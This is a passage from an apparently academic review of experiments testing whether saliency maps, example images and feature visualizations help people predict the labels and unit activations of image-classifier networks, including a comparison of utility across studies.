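| Maps and examples | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Maps clearly helped people predict the network's errors but made their predictions slightly worse when the network was right. Examples helped less with errors and worsened the other predictions more. Judging by Folke and colleagues' coefficients (1.01 and 0.46), maps improved predictions on adversarial images about twice as much as examples did, although they write that it was about four times as much. They think maps helped more with adversarial images than with ordinary errors because the network tends to rely on strange features in adversarial images.

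In 2022, Yang and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with the same design. One group of 46 people saw saliency maps and another group of 41 did not. The network labelled 30 photographs correctly and 59 incorrectly. People without maps expected it to give the true label 73% of the time. Maps made people about 14 percentage points more accurate at predicting the network's label when the network was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right, although the 3-point drop could easily be due to chance.

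As in the 2021 experiment, the overall effect depends on how often the network is right. Taken at face value, the gain and the loss would cancel out for a network that is right about 82% of the time. For one that is right 80% of the time, maps would raise people's overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. This helps explain why the gain from maps is often so small. People who assume that an accurate network is right already predict most of its answers. Maps help them foresee a few errors, but any correct answers that maps lead them to doubt reduce that gain.

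The same experiment tested the theory that people compare a map with the one they would have drawn themselves for each label. To find out what people would draw, Yang and colleagues asked 137 others to circle the regions that mattered for one label or the other. If $e$ is the map, $x$ the photograph and $c$ a label, the theory predicts that people will believe in $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}, \qquad p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda(1 - s_c)}.$$

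Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of people who choose $c$ without a map, $s_c$ is the similarity between the map and the drawings for $c$, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly belief falls as the two become less alike.

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a toaster "quill", and 80% of people who see no map expect "toaster". If the map has a similarity of 0.8 to the drawings for "quill" and 0.2 to those for "toaster", and $\lambda$ is 3, seeing the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by $e^{3 \times 0.6} \approx 6$. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 6:4, so about 60% of people should now expect "quill". If the map had marked the toaster instead, even more people would have wrongly expected "toaster".

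Across the 89 photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Some of this match arises because the theory starts from the answers of people who saw no maps. But the theory predicted people's answers significantly better than that starting point alone, so people seem to respond to what the map shows. Maps made people's answers worse on 33 of the 89 photographs, and the theory largely predicted these cases too.

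The work on belief projection comes from one research group, and these experiments all used the same network and offered only two labels, one of which was always correct. Müller cites four publications for the finding that maps help people most when the network is wrong, and two of them are the studies by Folke and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. Other groups would need to repeat the result with other tasks before anyone could rely on the size of the effects.

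### Can people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that when a person makes a decision with an AI's advice, an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify that the advice is correct.

In the main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through, so even here the person can only verify that a way through exists.

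Explanations like this could make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who can identify 80% of a set of images alone and gets advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person could recognise every correct answer when they saw it, they would accept those and work out the rest, and their accuracy would be

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%.$$

A saliency map rarely lets a person check whether the network's label is right. If a network mistakes one bird for another, the map may highlight the bird's head, which is a sensible place to look even when the label is wrong. A network can also give the right label for a bad reason, and a person who sees the strange map may then reject a correct answer. Even someone who avoids this mistake still has to identify the bird without help.

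Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. They look for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

| Does the explanation allow verification? | Clear success | Unclear | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, the team did better than either the person or the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

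The apparently perfect split depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allow verification. All five successes come from maze tasks or from question answering, where a quoted passage can show whether an answer is right. Only three of the 29 results come from image classification, and none of these is a clear success. The table therefore can't separate the effect of a verifiable explanation from that of an easily checked task.

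Complementary performance is also a stricter test than beating a no-explanation baseline. If a network is right 90% of the time and an explanation raises the team's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the explanation has helped, but the team is still less accurate than the network alone, so the result counts as a failure in this table. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about single cases and accept that explanations may be useful for finding a model's faults, so their claim doesn't conflict with the benefits Müller found for detecting biases.

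The idea does fit the results for nearest neighbours, which helped people judge labels for everyday objects but misled them about unfamiliar dog breeds. Fok and Weld recognise that how far people can verify an answer varies by degree and depends on what they know, but their table lists nearest neighbours among the explanations that don't allow verification.

They also predict that an explanation helps more when it lets people check the alternatives. If an AI has to say which of three exits is closest, showing the path to one exit won't help much, but showing the shortest path to each exit should. They did not test this, but it fits the results of *PCNN*, where examples from several likely species helped people reject wrong bird labels but also led them to reject some correct ones.

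### Why people accept wrong answers

When people can't check an answer, they have to decide how much to trust it, and explanations often increase their trust for poor reasons. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people trusted the AI more simply because it gave an explanation, sometimes regardless of how good the explanation was. People may also look for reasons to agree with an answer they have already seen, or ignore the explanation because studying it takes effort.

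A saliency map that looks sensible can mislead people. Müller reports that people tend to conclude that a network is correct when the map marks an informative area. In one study, well-placed maps led people to agree with the network whether it was right or wrong. In another, maps made people agree more with the network's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. This may partly explain why people in *HIVE* accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw.

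Accepting a wrong answer isn't always a bad decision, though. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. Suppose someone who can identify few dog breeds uses a network that is right 80% of the time. Unless they can tell which labels are wrong, their best strategy is to accept every label, including the wrong ones. In an experiment where half of the labels are wrong, this person will seem to over-rely on the network, even though the same behaviour would work well in ordinary use. Accepting many errors is better evidence of a problem if people had some way of spotting them.

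One remedy is to make people think before they accept the advice, for example by having the AI present evidence for and against several answers without recommending one. According to Fok and Weld, such measures can make people engage more with explanations, but they also take more time and effort. An explanation that is easy to check would reduce that time and effort.

### Better displays or better-trained users

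Perhaps the explanations contain enough information but present it badly. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied whether interactive displays would help. Their 24 participants had different levels of experience with machine learning and birds, and all had an academic or research affiliation. Each of them tried heatmaps, concept explanations and prototypes of bird photographs, in four versions:

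- a static picture;
- a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation;
- labels that connected regions of the picture with the names of bird parts when the user moved the mouse over them;
- menus for changing parts of the bird, such as the colour of its wing, and watching the prediction and explanation change.

Participants found it easiest to connect regions with bird parts when they had the labels, and they preferred the labels to the static picture. Twelve said that the slider made explanations less overwhelming. The six menus had two options each, which gave 64 possible birds. Twenty people found the menus useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, but 12 found them overwhelming or confusing. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one part at a time and changed it back before trying another.

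The menus also helped some people learn to read the explanations. Sixteen participants were confused by the static concept explanation, in which a line through a concept meant it was absent from the picture. Six people interpreted it more accurately after changing parts of the bird and seeing what happened.

None of this shows that people understood a classifier better. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. The explanations were mock-ups, and participants were asked to name the parts of the bird that were most and least important according to the explanation. They never had to predict the model's answers or catch its errors. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that interactive explanations could encourage confirmation bias if people keep changing the picture until the explanation matches what they already believe.

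Studies that measured performance give only modest support to the idea that explanations fail because of how they are displayed. In 2021, Yang and colleagues showed some people maps as colours and others as a blur over the unimportant parts, and found no significant difference. Letting users choose which patches a bird classifier could use raised their accuracy by less than one point. But the structured attention graphs of Shitole and colleagues worked less well without their links or highlighting. These graphs contained the information people needed for the task, so making it easier to find could help, whereas a clearer map of the foxes would still show only which parts of the image the network had used.

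Which examples people see may matter as much as how the examples look. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied how to choose images and maps that together summarise a classifier's behaviour well. Someone who sees only a few typical successes is unlikely to learn when the classifier fails, however well they read the maps.

There is little evidence on whether training would help. Müller found only two studies that examined the role of AI expertise. In one, experts looking for bugs relied on saliency maps more than less experienced people did. In the other, experts who classified everyday objects gained no more from maps than lay people had. Short instructions are not always enough, since people who saw discovered concepts in Sixt and colleagues' experiment scored below chance despite tutorials. But most of these experiments lasted minutes or at most a few hours. An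 engineer who used the same kind of map every day, and regularly found out whether their conclusions were right, might learn to read it much better.

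## How do these results compare with human experiments on feature visualizations?

Saliency maps, prototypes and concept explanations all aim to help people understand a classifier's output. A feature visualization instead explains a single unit inside the network, usually one feature map. It is an image that software synthesises to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The software starts from random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's average activation. In the notation of the Grad-CAM formula, it searches for the image

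$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}^k(x).$$

This search alone tends to produce noisy images, so researchers add constraints that make them look more natural. Some of the resulting images seem to show quite clearly whether a unit responds to, say, an eye or a dog's whole face. A simpler way to explain a unit is to show the ordinary photographs that activate it most.

### Choosing between two photographs

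Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic feature visualizations with natural photographs as explanations of individual units in an Inception network trained on ImageNet. For each question, participants saw two new photographs, one that activated a unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and chose the one they thought activated it more. One side of the screen also showed nine reference images with strong activations, and the other side showed nine with weak activations. The references were either feature visualizations or photographs, and a baseline condition had none.

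Ten people who knew about convolutional networks were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

In a follow-up with 10 experts and 13 non-experts, the gap for the same display was larger, with people scoring 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The experts did no better than the non-experts. When people saw only one strongly activating reference instead of 18 images, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image.

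Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly need to understand how networks respond to ordinary images. The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as any of the photographs. When the researchers stopped the synthesis early to match the photographs' activations, the resulting images hardly resembled meaningful features.

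The experiment also addressed a suspicion that published feature visualizations are unusually clear examples. People did only slightly better on units researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and photographs were still more helpful than the synthetic images. Opinions of the synthetic images varied widely, and their average rating for intuitiveness was neutral.

### Covering part of a photograph

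Supporters of feature visualizations argue that a synthetic image isolates what causes a unit to respond. Photographs do this less well because a dog's eyes, for example, nearly always appear with the rest of its face. If this is right, synthetic images should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's response.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 250 crowd workers. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. They had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

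Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic reference images and 60% of the time with no references. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs in which all but the most important part was blurred. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but synthetic images were not significantly better than the other three.

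People without references scored above 50% because the photograph itself contains clues. Someone who always chose the copy that hid less of the main object would have been correct about 63% of the time without knowing anything about the unit. People with references scored only about 4 points higher than that. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the low scores.

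Im and colleagues asked people to predict the effect of blurring part of an image. Saliency maps brought a similarly small gain, which was not significant.

### Larger and newer networks

A large network might be easier to understand unit by unit, because it has room for a separate unit for each feature. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by giving the two-photograph task to more than 1,900 crowd workers. The questions covered 767 units from nine networks, which differed in size, design and amount of training data.

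People scored about 80% with photographs as references, whichever network the units came from. Scores were slightly lower for a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, than for the Inception network from almost a decade earlier, but most differences between networks were not significant. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs. They helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one of the same design, but still far less than photographs did.

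The 80% score also depends on easy questions. The test photographs came from the two extremes of each unit's activations, as in the original experiment. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. People who can recognise what activates a unit most may therefore know little about how it responds to other images.

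A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar images look. For each test photograph $q$, it computes

$$\Delta(q) = (\text{average similarity to the strong references}) - (\text{average similarity to the weak references}).$$

If one photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 and the other has 0.4 and 0.5, the differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the program chooses the first photograph. The program's scores correlated at 0.98 with people's average scores for the networks and at 0.80 with their scores for individual units. It also correctly predicted which units 236 new participants would find easiest and hardest.

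This is much better evidence for an automatic substitute than there is for saliency maps, because the researchers compared the program's performance with people's on the same task. They then applied the program to 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tend to have units that are less interpretable. But the program's success suggests that people can solve most of the task by matching images that look alike, which may not require much understanding of the unit.

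### A shortcut in the task

People can sometimes find the right photograph by ruling out the wrong one. If the weakly activating references show monkeys and one of the two test photographs also shows a monkey, they can choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to. A few of Borowski and colleagues' participants had already reported using this strategy.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tried to stop people from relying on image category by choosing weak references from the same categories as the strong ones, but they report only partial success. With this control, people scored 76.2% on single units of a ResNet-50 and 85.1% on combinations of units found by CRAFT. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the images that activate it most strongly can be hard to summarise.

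In 2026, Colin and colleagues measured how much the shortcut helps. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People still scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer. In the 2023 experiment, the scores for these two networks had been 83% and 80%. The gains over the new baselines are

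$$83 - 60.0 = 23.0, \qquad 80 - 53.6 = 26.4,$$

which puts the transformer ahead. Each baseline has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the 2023 scores have their own, so the new order is uncertain too. Still, the original ranking clearly can't be trusted.

In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues used tasks that did not require people to rule out a wrong photograph. In the clicking task, where chance is 50, people scored 86 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose networks of similar size. People scored lowest for DINOv2, one of these four, but were most confident when describing its features.

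### How large is the gain?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The table shows this difference for experiments on units and for three of the earlier experiments on classifiers' labels.

| What people predicted | Explanation | Without it | With it | Difference |
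|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph activates a unit more | Photographs | about 50% | 92% | about +42 |
| Which photograph activates a unit more | Synthetic images | about 50% | 82% | about +32 |
| Which covered copy activates a unit more | Synthetic images | 60% | 67% | +7 |
| Husky or wolf | Grad-CAM maps | 61.6% | 82.5% | +20.9 |
| Whether a network reports a cat or horse | LRP maps | 55.1% | 60.7% | +5.6 |
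| Which wrong label a network gave | Five saliency maps | 73% | 63% | −10 |

These differences come from separate experiments with different people, images and levels of difficulty, so they don't show that feature visualizations are better explanations than saliency maps. People's existing knowledge probably explains part of the contrast. Someone who sees a horse can guess that a classifier will label it "horse", but knowing about horses doesn't help them guess which of two photographs activates an arbitrary unit. People therefore have almost no basis for guessing about a unit without an explanation, whereas their guesses about labels are often right already, and an explanation can only improve them by correcting the wrong ones. The experiment with covered photographs fits this account, because people could get some answers right by looking for the main object, and the gain from references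 was small.

Sixt and colleagues invented their two animals partly to keep prior knowledge out of the experiment. Discovered concepts still worked poorly, so such knowledge can't be the only obstacle.

The tasks also differ in what people have to do with the explanation. In the two-photograph task, the references stay on the screen, and participants look for the test photograph that resembles the strongly activating ones, much as in the matching tests for concepts. The husky-and-wolf task demanded more, because people had to apply what they had learned to images without maps. As with concepts, people can recognise what a unit responds to without knowing which labels it supports.

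### Parallels between the two sets of experiments

In both sets of experiments, plain images usually did at least as well as more elaborate explanations. Photographs explained units as well as synthetic images did, or better. For whole decisions, nearest neighbours did better than heatmaps with everyday objects, though not reliably with dog breeds. A sorted grid of images also did better than discovered concepts.

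In both kinds of study, how useful an explanation seems depends on what it is compared with. The synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' experiment seem very useful compared with no images, but rather poor compared with photographs. People's confidence is also unreliable in both kinds of study. It was misplaced for DINOv2's features and for Integrated Gradients in the border experiment.

The researchers draw some of these connections themselves. Sixt and colleagues cite Borowski and colleagues' result as evidence that examples can be more useful than complex visualizations. They also cite Alqaraawi and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues, who found that people often rely more on a model's predictions than on explanations. Borowski and colleagues include their own experiment in a table with the saliency-map studies by Alqaraawi and colleagues, Chu and colleagues, and Shen and Huang,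 and note that only theirs tested features inside the network. In their 2024 paper, Colin and colleagues present feature visualizations as an attempt to show what the network detects, which saliency maps leave out.

The similar results may have a common cause, for example that people learn more easily from real images than from abstract displays, but this is a further inference. None of these studies gave the same participants both kinds of task, so it is also unknown whether people who understand a network's units are better at predicting its labels. CRAFT's results weakly suggest that they are. Its combinations of units are easier to recognise than single units, and its explanations improved people's predictions of labels in two of three tasks. But those results come from different participants, and the explanations also included heatmaps.

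In a direct test, one group would learn about the units that matter most for a few classes from photographs, and another group would learn about them from synthetic images. A control group would see only example images with the network's labels. Everyone would then predict the network's labels for new images, including many that the network gets wrong.
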